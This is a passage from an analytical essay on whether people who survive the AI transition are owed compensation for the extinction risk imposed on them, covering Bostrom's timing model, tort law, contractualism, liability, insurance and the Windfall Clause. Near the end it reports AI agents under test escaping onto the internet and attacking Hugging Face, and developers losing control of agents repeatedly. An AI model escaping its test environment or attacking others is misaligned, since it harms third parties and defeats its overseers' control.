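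Private individuals, pension funds and governments could all buy in, with a possible limit of 20% for any one country. In June 2025, Anthropic and several other leading developers were still private, but people could already invest in Alphabet, Meta and many suppliers to AI developers. But shares go to those who can pay for them, and Bostrom notes that the richest 1% of people own almost half of the world's wealth. The girl in Azerbaijan would bear the same risk of extinction as a billionaire and own nothing. Bostrom suggests that governments, charities or religious organisations could invest for people like her. Azerbaijan's state oil fund might do this, but it would be paying for her share in a gamble in which her life is already at stake.

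Bostrom compares this inequality with what nationalisation would produce. If the United States nationalised AI development, 95.8% of the world's population would own none of it. He measures the inequality of each arrangement with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. It is about 0.96 for a project that Americans own equally and nobody else owns, and perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide ownership of shares.

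This is a fair answer to someone who wants to replace private companies with an American government project, although the difference between the two figures is small. The answer also depends on who ends up with the money. Bostrom points out that the United States could tax AI companies and send part of the proceeds abroad, but it could do the same with the profits of a national project. And the comparison doesn't resolve the girl's complaint, because if someone gambles with your life and gives you nothing, the fact that others would have treated you even worse is not much of a defence.

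Bostrom also argues that people may not need to own shares. If one slightly generous person ended up with 1,000 galaxies and gave away 0.1% of them, everyone now alive could have about ten solar systems. That would satisfy nearly any personal need that doesn't depend on having more than other people. Bostrom acknowledges that this might not happen, and that it may seem too unrealistic to reassure anyone beforehand. Another difficulty is that the girl would depend on the owner's goodwill, whereas a staked share would be hers by right. If she did receive the gift, though, it would make her far richer than any fixed payment for the risk would.

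A more serious objection to open investment is that founders and early investors would gain the most, even though some of them increased the danger. Someone who refuses to invest in an AI company because it endangers everyone faces the same risk as those who invest, but gets none of the profits. This is almost the reverse of what the risk-bearing argument recommends. It is as if Murphy had lived to collect a large insurance payout himself, then let the people whose money he took buy a share of it.

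One could reply that investors followed the rules of the time, so confiscating their gains afterwards would be unfair. It would also weaken the property rights on which Bostrom's model depends. These are good reasons not to take everything from investors, but they still allow substantial taxation. Under the full version of the model, governments would promise not to nationalise the companies or impose special punitive taxes on them. Governments could still tax profits in the ordinary way, and might tax extremely large fortunes more heavily. It is hard to decide how high such taxes could go before investors regarded them as confiscation.

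A government could also require AI companies to issue free shares to every living person, including children. The girl would then get part of the gains without having to buy it, and without anyone having to prove that she already owned it. If she could sell the shares immediately, she might soon have only a little cash, like most of the American families who received land warrants in the nineteenth century. Banning sales until after the transition would prevent this, but it would also stop poor people from using the money before a transition they might not survive.

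## Whether a good outcome already compensates the survivors

The fourth premise of the risk-bearing argument is that the benefits of a good AI transition don't cancel what survivors are owed for the risk they bore. Every proposal to compensate them, whether in money, stars or shares, assumes that somebody still owes them something. An AI company could deny this by arguing that if the transition cures people's diseases and adds centuries to their lives, they will have gained far more than any court would award them for the danger.

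### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives the best reason to doubt this premise. Refusing to build superintelligence does not make people safe, because about 170,000 die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. Building it therefore differs from playing Russian roulette, to which some writers have compared it, since a person who refuses to play roulette is safe.

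Bostrom prefers to compare humanity with a patient who has advanced heart disease. Without bypass surgery, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small risk of death each day. The operation might kill the patient at once, but if it works, the patient will live many more years in better health.

The simplest version of the argument compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, since global life expectancy at birth is about 73 and half the world's population is older than 30 or so. With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

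(1 − x) · 1400 > 40.

The two sides are equal when the risk, x, is about 97%. At any lower risk, the average person can expect to live longer with superintelligence than without it.

The general condition is

x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀),

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly chances of dying before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after. If life afterwards is twice as good, the break-even risk rises to almost 99%.

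Bostrom considers 1,400 years a conservative figure, but the result depends heavily on it. If superintelligence adds only 20 years to the average person's remaining life, the break-even risk is 33%. The result also depends on how much people care about the distant future. Someone who discounts future years at 3% a year gives a year of life 23 years from now about half the weight of a year now. Adding 3 percentage points to both annual death rates accounts for this discounting, and lowers the break-even risk for a 1,400-year life from 97% to 44%.

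| Life after a successful launch | Break-even risk, no discounting | Break-even risk, 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years, same quality | 97% | 44% |
| 1,400 years, twice as good | 99% | 72% |
| 60 years, same quality | 33% | 15% |
| 60 years, twice as good | 67% | 58% |

People may also value extra years less when they already have many. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. Bostrom allows for this with a curve from health economics on which each extra year is worth slightly less than the one before. Applying this curve directly to 40 and 1,400 years lowers the break-even risk only from 97% to about 93%.

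Nearly all these figures are far above the average estimate of 16% in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Only the most pessimistic combination in the table, a short gain with discounting and no improvement in quality, comes close to 16%. So if Bostrom's assumptions are roughly right, the average person has better prospects with superintelligence than without it, despite the danger.

### Better prospects and the debt

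The possibility that a good outcome already compensates survivors is a serious problem for the risk-bearing argument. McCarthy requires risk imposers only to leave people's prospects no worse than they would have been without the risk. At a 10% risk of extinction, the life expectancy of the girl in Azerbaijan would rise from perhaps 40 years to 1,260. If that is the right comparison, she has no net loss to compensate. The earlier calculations of how much richer survivors would have to be assumed that success would not lengthen their lives. Without that assumption, survivors usually need no payment to be compensated.

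But the girl gains these years only if the new medicine reaches her. If AI succeeds and nobody gives her the treatment, a 10% risk of death has taken four years off her life expectancy and given her nothing in return. Without discounting, she breaks even if success gives her a one-in-300 chance of living 1,400 years, or about a one-in-seven chance with 3% discounting. It is hard to believe that a one-in-300 chance of a treatment makes up for a one-in-ten chance of death. The calculation gives this result only because it treats 1,400 years as exactly 35 times as good as 40.

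A guarantee of treatment would be much better, and would be a form of the benefit-sharing that Bostrom and his co-authors recommended in their earlier paper. The benefits of success are then a way to compensate the girl, but until she gets them, they are no reason to think she has been compensated.

Nozick's objection to forced exchanges would still apply, since compensation that lets someone break even is only the minimum. But his objection is about how people divide the benefits, and a girl who gains a thousand years of healthy life has received much more than the minimum.

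### Gold from the sky

In 1999 the philosopher Seana Shiffrin described a case in which a benefit doesn't seem to cancel a debt. A rich man wants to share his wealth with the people of a nearby island, who are already reasonably comfortable, but he can't communicate with them. He flies over and drops cubes of gold worth $5 million each, taking care not to hit anybody. One cube breaks an islander's arm. The islander keeps the gold and admits that he is better off overall, but he isn't sure he would have agreed to the risk if the rich man could have asked him.

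The rich man still seems to owe the injured man an apology and the cost of treating his broken arm. Telling him to pay the doctor out of the gold would be a poor answer, since his neighbours got gold without a broken arm.

Shiffrin's explanation is that we may sometimes injure people without their consent to save them from something worse, but not merely to make them better off. A rescuer may break an unconscious driver's arm while pulling her from a burning car. The islanders were in no such danger. On this view, AI developers can't justify risking people's lives by offering them galaxies, which are a pure benefit like the gold. Curing a fatal disease is more like a rescue, and Bostrom's argument relies almost entirely on preventing deaths, so Shiffrin's example weakens it less than one might expect.

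The islander also has a broken arm, whereas people who come through the transition safely are uninjured. If every cube had missed, few people would think the rich man owed the islanders compensation on top of the gold.

American tort law makes a related distinction in section 920 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of court-made rules. Porat and Posner (2014) explain in *Offsetting Benefits* that a court may reduce damages if the wrongful act also brought a "special benefit to the interest of the plaintiff that was harmed". Suppose a patient asks a surgeon only to examine an ear, but the surgeon operates on it. The operation is painful but prevents worse pain later, so the court can take the prevented pain into account when setting damages. Benefits to a different interest generally don't count. In a 1921 case from Vermont, someone wrongfully flooded a landowner's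 property, and the owner cut ice from the frozen water and sold it. The court did not let the wrongdoer subtract the owner's profit from the damages.

AI development endangers people's lives, so under this rule a longer life would count in the developers' favour and a galaxy would not. Excluding the galaxy helps the survivors' claim only somewhat, because the longer life is what makes their prospects so much better.

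The rule has two limits that help the survivors more. A court should reduce damages only as far as is fair, and a wrongdoer can't force a benefit on someone who doesn't want it. Courts disagree about how the rule applies to patients who never properly agreed to an operation. In *Warren v. Schecter* (1997), a surgeon operated on a woman's stomach ulcer without warning her of some risks. The operation cured the ulcer but caused a bone disease, and a California court held that she could recover all the resulting damages. Other courts have refused to hold doctors liable when a treatment that the patient would have declined did more good than harm.

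Compensation can also leave someone better off than before. Encarnacion (2024), in *Making Whole, Making Better, and Accommodating Resilience*, challenges the conventional view that it never should, and notes that courts may sometimes award such sums. The survivors' good fortune therefore doesn't automatically rule out their claim.

Porat and Posner think the law should drop the same-interest rule, partly because courts have never made clear what an interest is. They would generally subtract from damages any benefit that isn't somebody else's loss, provided the wrongful act made the benefit more likely. If a careless driver injures a woman on her way to the airport and the plane she misses then crashes, the driver can't subtract the benefit of her survival, because injuring people on their way to the airport doesn't generally make them safer.

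To apply this test to AI, we have to decide what the developers did wrong. If it was wrong to build superintelligence at all, the cures count in their favour, because building it made the cures more likely. If it was wrong only to build it carelessly, the cures mostly don't count, because careful developers would have produced them too, though perhaps later.

### AI never, AI later or AI now

Suppose a drunk ambulance driver takes you to hospital. You arrive safely, and the doctors save your life. You are much better off than you would have been with no ambulance, but that doesn't excuse the extra danger, because you could have had a sober driver who would also have got you there.

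Bostrom's 97% compares superintelligence now with no superintelligence ever. A third possibility is superintelligence later, with a lower risk. Suppose launching now carries a 20% risk of extinction, and two more years of safety work would lower it to 5%. On Bostrom's assumptions, the average person's life expectancy is then

- 40 years if nobody ever launches it
- 1,120 years if developers launch it now
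- about 1,267 years if they wait two years.

Launching now gives the average person 1,080 more years than never launching, and 147 fewer than waiting. Whether the launch helped or harmed them depends on whether we compare it with never launching or with waiting.

About 5% of people would die of other causes during the two-year wait, which is why the loss isn't larger. If developers could have reduced the risk to 5% without any delay, for instance by spending more on testing, all 15 percentage points of extra risk were avoidable, and they lowered the average person's life expectancy by 210 years.

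If developers had a duty to take the safer course, we should compare how survivors fare with how they would have fared had AI arrived later, because that is what the duty required. The general benefits of AI then don't excuse the avoidable risk, though they may well excuse the remaining 5% risk, which people had to accept to get those benefits at all.

In Bostrom's own models, some delay before launch is often best. One formula gives the best delay if safety work reduces the risk by a constant proportion each year. If the risk starts at 20% and halves every year, the best delay is about two and a half years, by which time the risk is 3.4%. If the risk falls by only 10% a year, the best delay is about eight months, because a longer wait would lose more lives than it saved.

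In a more detailed model, Bostrom separates the years before superintelligence is ready from any pause after that. Once researchers have the finished system, they can study it directly and use it for safety work, so he expects unusually fast safety progress in the first weeks or months. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the capability quickly and then perhaps pausing briefly before full deployment. The model does not justify a company's refusal to spend a few months making a finished system much safer.

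Critics of the paper have objected that ordinary medicine, or narrower AI systems that help biologists, might slow ageing without the danger of superintelligence. Bostrom says in the paper that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, because most people alive now would still be there to benefit. But he gives no probability there for such a breakthrough. In reply to his critics, he agreed that better longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but said that progress so far had been slow.

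Developers might argue in their defence that the safer course was never available. A pause could push the work into secret projects or less careful countries, and Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways it could backfire. A single company might also say that if it had waited, a rival would have launched at the same risk. The first defence may be good, depending on the facts. The second is weaker, because in Perry's example of the two fires, neither person can escape liability by blaming the other.

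Even if the avoidable risk creates a debt, the debt is small relative to the resources of the cosmos. On the logarithmic curve used earlier, compensating a survivor for an extra 15 points of risk would take about two and a half times the consumption they would otherwise have had, or more if the transition had already made them rich.

### What the model leaves out

The most common objection to Bostrom's paper is that it counts only the interests of people who already exist. One critic compared this to being willing to kill any number of strangers to avoid dying. Bostrom answered that he was exploring one part of a more complicated moral view, a part he wouldn't adopt alone. The objection matters a great deal to whether anyone should build superintelligence, but less to the survivors' claim, which depends on what existing people have gained or lost.

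But existing people care about more than their own lifespans. Bostrom points out that people who love their children have a reason to wait and people who love their parents have a reason to hurry, and he thinks these may roughly cancel out. He left people's wish for humanity to survive to a later analysis. That omission matters when judging whether a good outcome already compensates someone, because a woman who cares more about humanity's survival than about her own may lose more from a 10% risk of extinction than she gains from the prospect of a very long life.

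Other critics pointed out that some outcomes could be worse than death. If a few people controlled superintelligence, they could keep everyone else in permanent servitude. The formula excludes this possibility because it assumes that life after a successful launch is worth living. Survivors of a good transition have escaped this danger too, but developers still imposed it on them. Counting it would lower the break-even figures.

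Some critics also objected that the surgery comparison ignores what the patient wants. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that a study of the odds can inform the choice whoever makes it. This is a fair defence, because the paper doesn't recommend a particular policy. But it also means the paper can't be used to excuse developers who went ahead without asking, because a surgeon who operates on an unwilling adult wrongs them even if the odds are excellent.

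### A child, a dying patient and someone who has had enough

An average doesn't show the large differences between people. Bostrom acknowledges that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are young, healthy and comfortable, because they have less to lose and less time left to wait.

A patient with one year to live might gain an immediate cure and 1,400 more years from a successful launch. For this patient, launching is worth any risk of death below 99.9%, or below 97% with 3% discounting. A 20% risk is therefore an excellent gamble, and a two-year delay would be fatal. It would be strange for the patient to be cured and then demand payment because the launch had not come later.

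A healthy ten-year-old who would otherwise be certain to live another 70 years is in a very different position. Without discounting, her break-even risk is still 95%. With 3% discounting, it is about 10%, because the 70 years she would have anyway are worth nearly as much to her as 1,400 years. A launch at a 20% risk would then make her prospects worse than if nobody had ever built superintelligence. Whether anyone should discount a child's future on her behalf is debatable, but even without discounting, she loses over 200 years of life expectancy if developers launch at a 20% risk when waiting two years would have reduced it to 5%.

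Some people don't want a greatly extended life. Bostrom uses the term "full cup" for the view that about 70 years is enough. A 30-year-old who wants to live to 80, but not beyond, loses five years of life expectancy to a 10% risk of extinction and gains no extra years that she values. She breaks even only if the rest of her life becomes about 11% better, which new medicine and greater wealth could easily achieve. At a 50% risk, the rest of her life would have to become twice as good.

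Bostrom suspects that people hold the full cup view mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year to spend the rest in excellent health. This is good evidence that very old people value their time, but it doesn't show that everyone would want another thousand years. If someone sincerely doesn't want those years, developers can't count them as compensation, just as a wrongdoer can't reduce the damages by forcing a benefit on the victim.

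People who live through the danger but die before the benefits arrive have the clearest complaint. Around 62 million people die each year. If new treatments took a year to reach everyone after a safe launch, tens of millions might die having borne the whole risk and received almost nothing for it.

### Justifying the gamble to each person

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his model could also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. The simple formula would then justify a launch that was certain to kill 97 of every 100 people and gave the other three 1,400 years each, because the average of 42 years is better than 40. A critic cited this as a reason to reject the formula.

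Contractualists, who follow a moral theory developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, are less willing to let one person's gain make up for another's loss. They think an action is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. To decide what people could reasonably reject, they compare individuals' objections one at a time, without adding them up, so they can't defend a launch by showing that it is good on average.

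Contractualists disagree about which objections to compare when outcomes are uncertain. In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) defends ex ante contractualism, on which objections depend on each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. In one of Frick's examples, discussed in Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, a deadly virus threatens a million children. One vaccine would certainly save them all but leave each with a lame leg. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of complete protection and a 0.1% chance of death. About 1,000 children will die if doctors use the second vaccine, but beforehand it may still be the better choice for every child, and on Frick's view this can justify using it.

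If superintelligence improved every person's prospects in the same way, ex ante contractualism could justify the risk to each of them. This is a better argument than one from averages. But the girl in Azerbaijan is like the vaccinated children only if she can count on getting the treatment. The discounting child and the 30-year-old who doesn't want a longer life may not gain at all.

The theory also gives a surprising answer about whether to launch now or later. At a 20% risk, the patient with a year to live loses about 1,120 years of life expectancy if developers wait two years, while the ten-year-old loses about 210 if they don't. If these years measure the strength of their objections, the patient's is stronger, and because contractualists don't add objections together, it would prevail even if every child on Earth objected. One dying patient's objection could then justify raising everyone's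 risk of extinction by 15 percentage points. A contractualist could avoid this by giving more weight to a child's loss of an ordinary lifetime than to a patient's loss of centuries that no human has ever had, but then a long life would also count for less as compensation.

Ex post contractualism looks instead at the harms we can expect somebody to suffer. In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer (2025) gives the example of Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm to debris from a passing plane. Ten million people live under the flight paths, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being injured this way, so it is almost certain that someone will be hit. Ex ante contractualism can permit the flights because each person's risk is tiny. But Endörfer argues that it can't explain why Jeb should be compensated for the full loss of his arm, since beforehand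 he could object only to a one-in-a-million chance of losing it.

*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) warns that looking at actual harms makes the risks of most public policy hard to justify, while looking only at expected outcomes may turn contractualism into ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suikkanen proposes a compromise that counts both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live under. On that view, a survivor who came to no harm could still have an objection, though a weaker one than Jeb's.

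A 10% risk of extinction is 100,000 times as large as Jeb's risk, but it will most likely harm nobody. Endörfer gives full weight only to harms that are almost certain to happen to someone, so even this version of ex post contractualism might discount the objection to extinction. It would not discount the objection of people who die just before the new medicine reaches them, because after a safe launch there will almost certainly be such people. Telling them that they once had excellent prospects would answer them no better than it answers Jeb. They would have the strongest claim of anyone who came through the danger, but they would need the treatment to arrive sooner, since a share of the cosmos would be of little use to people who will soon be dead.

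## Whether those who impose the risk can pay for it

The fifth premise of the risk-bearing argument is that someone owes the survivors their share of the cosmos and is able to pay it. The natural candidates are those who put everyone in danger. When blasting at a quarry throws rocks into the next village, the villagers expect the quarry to pay, not some other village or their own grandchildren. But a great many people imposed the risk of the AI transition, and together they own far less than the share the survivors would be owed.

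### Dividing the responsibility

Developers design and train advanced AI systems using their employees' work and investors' money. Chip makers supply the hardware, governments permit or sponsor the projects, and customers' payments help fund the next system. We could divide responsibility among them by how much each contributed to the danger, how much control they had over it, what they knew, or how much they stood to gain.

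If everyone who contributed to AI counted as imposing its risk, the group would include too many people. Training these systems requires advanced chips, but it also requires electricity and the teachers who taught the engineers mathematics. Control over the risk is a narrower criterion. A developer decides what to build, how long to test it and when to release it. A dominant chip maker can't make a system safe, but it could refuse to sell to a reckless company. Governments have the most control, because they can stop every developer in their territory.

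The leading developers can hardly claim ignorance of the risk. In November 2026 four nonprofits sued five AI companies, and the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) collects statements by the people who run them. In 2015 Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that in the meantime "there will be great companies created." Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%. Investors know too. Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective shareholders its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

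*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts large-scale harms from AI partly by what the AI's creators expected. Some creators don't expect their system to affect society much, and some expect a large effect but wrongly think it will be good. Others foresee the harm and accept it as a side effect of pursuing profit or influence, which the paper calls "willful indifference". A developer that publishes estimates of extinction risk and keeps building AI looks most like this last group, although one that spends heavily on reducing the risk is hardly indifferent. Basing what a company owes only on what it knew would also punish honesty, since a company could owe less by refusing to study the danger. A better standard is what the company could have found out with reasonable effort.

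How much someone gained helps decide who should pay first, but it is a poor guide to who did wrong. An early investor who made a billion dollars can afford to pay more than the engineer who designed the riskiest part of the system, even if the engineer did more to create the danger.

Lawmakers can simplify this by making one group liable. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill, would put all the liability on the developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models. It would exempt infrastructure providers, universities, ordinary users and businesses that deploy the models. Victims could collect the full amount from any developer involved, and the developers would divide the cost according to how much each contributed to the harm. If three developers were responsible for 50%, 30% and 20% of a disaster and the first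 went bankrupt, the victims could still collect everything from the other two.

One of the institute's reasons is that small companies have little ability to test or fix a model they didn't build. This is a good reason to excuse a start-up, but a weaker one to excuse a chip maker that can choose its customers. Existing contracts often push the cost onto customers instead. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a think-tank study, reports that OpenAI's standard terms generally limit what a business customer can recover, however large its loss, to what it paid OpenAI in the previous twelve months.

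Such a contract can't bind the girl in Azerbaijan, who never signed it. But the model bill would give her nothing after a safe transition, because it applies only once an AI model has killed at least 100 people or done other harm on a similar scale.

### "Someone else would have built it"

AI could also cause a disaster for which nobody is primarily responsible. Critch and Russell give the example of the 2010 "flash crash", when trading programs from many companies interacted in a way that took more than $1 trillion off the US stock market in minutes. In one of their fictional stories, companies automate their management one after another to keep up with competitors. People come to depend on the resulting network of automated businesses too much to shut it down, and it gradually uses up the resources they need to live.

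Responsibility for a risk can also go unassigned when everyone knows who is creating it. Suppose five companies are racing to build superintelligence and together create a 10% risk of extinction. If any one dropped out, the others would carry on, and the risk would fall only to 9.8%. If each company answers only for the difference it makes, the five together answer for only 1 of the 10 percentage points. But the whole risk would disappear if all five stopped, so it is more reasonable to divide the full 10% among them.

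Courts have sometimes divided responsibility in this way. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman said a drug her mother took during pregnancy had given her cancer. Many companies had made the same drug, and she couldn't identify the one that made her mother's pills. California's highest court allowed her to claim from the manufacturers in proportion to their shares of the market. AI developers could pay in proportion to the computing power they used to train their most advanced systems, perhaps with a discount for those that took more care.

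The excuse that someone else would have built superintelligence anyway fails for much the same reason. An assassin is still to blame even if the client had a second assassin ready. OpenAI made a related complaint when California sued it in November 2026 over a cyberattack by its AI agents. A spokesperson said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If that is true, it is a reason to sue the other labs as well, rather than to drop the case against OpenAI.

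A company has a better excuse if its rivals would have been more dangerous. Suppose a careful company builds superintelligence with an 8% risk of extinction, and a reckless company would otherwise have built it first with a 12% risk. The careful company has improved everyone's prospects. If the baseline in McCarthy's theory is what those prospects would have been without the careful company, that company may owe nothing.

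But most companies in a race probably think they are the careful one, and they can't all be right. A company that joins the race may also make the others hurry. And if it is competing only because others would, it should welcome a rule that stopped everybody. Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported that Anthropic had suggested a slowdown might benefit the world, provided its global peers agreed and someone could enforce it. A company that sincerely believed the excuse would say this, but so might one that expected the others never to agree.

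If superintelligence would have arrived anyway, its cures would have too. A developer who uses this argument to deny having added to the danger can't also claim survivors' extra centuries of life as compensation it gave them.

### Claimants who helped to create the danger

Many people with a claim have contributed slightly to the risk. Their pension funds own shares in AI companies, they buy AI products, and they vote for governments that let AI development continue. If everyone contributed equally, their claims would cancel out, as they do among drivers who endanger each other to the same degree.

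In fact, people's contributions are very unequal. Suppose we divided responsibility entirely by share ownership, and the shares of AI companies and their suppliers were worth $20 trillion, an average of about $2,400 per person. A teacher with $2,400 of these shares in her pension would have a debt equal to her claim, so she would get nothing. Someone with $24,000 of them would have a debt ten times as large as their claim. The girl in Azerbaijan, who owns no shares, would keep her whole claim.

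But this would be harsh on the teacher. She probably didn't choose the shares and can't tell the companies what to do, so she had almost no control over the danger. Her vote and her chatbot subscription gave her almost none either. Working out a small deduction for each of several billion people would also be expensive and intrusive. It would be fairer to leave her claim alone and take the payment out of the companies' profits, so that her pension automatically bears its part.

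If governments paid, taxpayers would be compensating themselves. American taxpayers who lived downwind of the nuclear tests helped fund the compensation they later received. A payment from the United States to the girl in Azerbaijan would instead move money from a country that allowed the danger to someone who had no say in it.

### Charging for a catastrophe before it happens

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the American law professor Gabriel Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large to compensate. Because extinction would leave nobody to sue, he proposes charging developers for the risk of catastrophe when they cause smaller accidents.

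Weil starts with strict liability, under which the injured person doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. In an example from Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?*, if your neighbour's pet tiger bites off your hand, the neighbour has to pay even if they took reasonable precautions. Most claims over AI would currently require proof of negligence. Weil's summary of the proposal, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, says this is difficult because the injured person has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and not building the system doesn't count as one.

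A court would then add punitive damages if the accident showed that the company was also running a risk too large to insure. Suppose a company deploys a system with a one-in-100 chance of causing a $100 million accident and a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. At $10 million per life, extinction would cost $82 quadrillion, so the expected cost of the second risk is $82 billion. The company pays only if the accident happens, which is one time in 100, so the court would have to charge it 100 times $82 billion, or $8.2 trillion, to make it bear the full expected cost.

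That is nearly five times Anthropic's November 2026 valuation of about $1.75 trillion. A company that can go bankrupt has little reason to worry about damages beyond what it owns, so even a one-in-a-million risk may be too large for this method.

Weil acknowledges other limits. The extra damages should apply only if the precautions that would have prevented the accident would also have reduced the larger risk. Otherwise, companies might learn to avoid small accidents without making extinction any less likely. The method also works poorly if smaller accidents are unlikely to precede a catastrophe. It would probably need new legislation, because American courts generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct and have no precedent for basing them on harms that never happened.

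If the money is meant as compensation, it would also go to the wrong people, because the victims of the small accident would collect $8.2 trillion for a danger that everyone had faced. This is less of a problem for Weil, who mainly wants to make companies more careful. A law meant to compensate the girl in Azerbaijan would have to pay the money into a fund for everyone.

Lawyers disagree about how much to rely on lawsuits. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, answers three critics who think lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate AI properly. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability would duplicate insurance cover and could cost the people it protects more than the extra safety is worth. This concern is serious for ordinary injuries but hardly applies to extinction, because nobody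 is insured against it.

To deal with bankruptcy, Weil suggests that legislatures require developers to carry insurance, with coverage that increases with the dangerous capabilities of their systems. A company could then train or release a powerful model only if an insurer agreed to cover it. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, add that insurance probably won't work without liability, which makes sense because a company that isn't liable for harm has little to insure.

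Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has called for compulsory insurance modelled on the nuclear industry's. In the American system, according to CSIS, each nuclear operator carries some private insurance, the whole industry shares the cost of a larger accident, and the federal government backs both. A July 2026 report by insurers and AI researchers outlined a version for AI with about $500 million of private insurance and an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars. A $30 billion fund would amount to less than $4 for each person alive.

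Developers have much less coverage than that today. CSIS cites a press report that OpenAI had up to $300 million in coverage for emerging AI risks. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance didn't fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and that the company warned investors a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover.

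An insurer could sell insurance against extinction cheaply and keep no reserves, since nobody would be left to make a claim. Compulsory insurance therefore gives insurers a financial reason to prevent disasters that leave survivors, but it reduces the risk of extinction only if the same precautions also work against extinction.

A levy on risk can be collected without an accident or a surviving victim. A regulator would estimate how much each project adds to the chance of extinction and charge the developer immediately, and governments could divide the money equally among everyone exposed. If each life is valued at $10 million, a developer would pay $82 billion for a one-in-a-million risk, and each person would get $10. Of these methods, a levy comes closest to what McCarthy's theory requires, because it compensates people while they are still in danger.

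The levy's main weakness is that nobody knows how to estimate the risk reliably. Two competent regulators might produce estimates that differ by a factor of a thousand, and the levies they set would differ by as much. If they agreed on a 1% risk, the levy would be $820 trillion, well over the world's total private wealth. No developer could pay that, so the levy would amount to a ban.

### California's case against OpenAI

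California's lawsuit against OpenAI is an early test of whether an AI developer is liable for endangering the public. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the attack was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times, and argues that the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments.

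Part of California's case against OpenAI relies on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. This resembles the risk-bearing argument, because the state doesn't have to show that each Californian was hurt. But the state is asking for something different. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) lists court orders to stop the alleged practices, the return of any money or property OpenAI improperly obtained, the surrender of any profits from the violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000, though it could count violations in other ways.

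None of this would pay people merely for being exposed to danger. The nonprofits' lawsuit against the five companies explicitly relies on the risk of extinction, but it seeks only an injunction. Both cases fit the view that a developer's first duty is to stop, and California's also fits the view that people shouldn't keep profits they made by endangering others. Even a direct victim can struggle to get more. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to strengthen the community's defences, and OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its study.

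### Promising the winnings in advance

Companies could also promise to share their gains before anyone knows which of them will succeed. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) proposed that AI companies commit to donating part of any profits too large to earn without an economically transformative breakthrough in AI. They were mainly concerned about unemployment, inequality and instability, but they also objected to a few companies taking the profits when "humanity at large will have borne the risk".

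The donation depends on a company's profits as a share of world output. The company gives nothing from profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. In the proposal's example, a company makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It would give 1% of about $2.4 trillion and 20% of about $2.3 trillion, for a total of $488 billion, or about $60 for each of 8.2 billion people.

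Such a promise is cheap when a company makes it early. O'Keefe and colleagues estimated that the promise would cost a company about $650 million in 2019 if the company had a 1% chance of ever earning these profits and would then owe $488 billion every year. They compared the promise to stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was small, and that eventually brought him more than $5 billion.

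Unlike a fine or an insurance policy, the clause could also scale with astronomical gains. A company whose profits made up nearly all of world output would have to donate almost 47% of them, and the donation would include wealth from other stars if the profits did. But profit is a poor measure of how much danger a company created. A careful company that won the race would pay far more than a reckless one that endangered everybody and lost.

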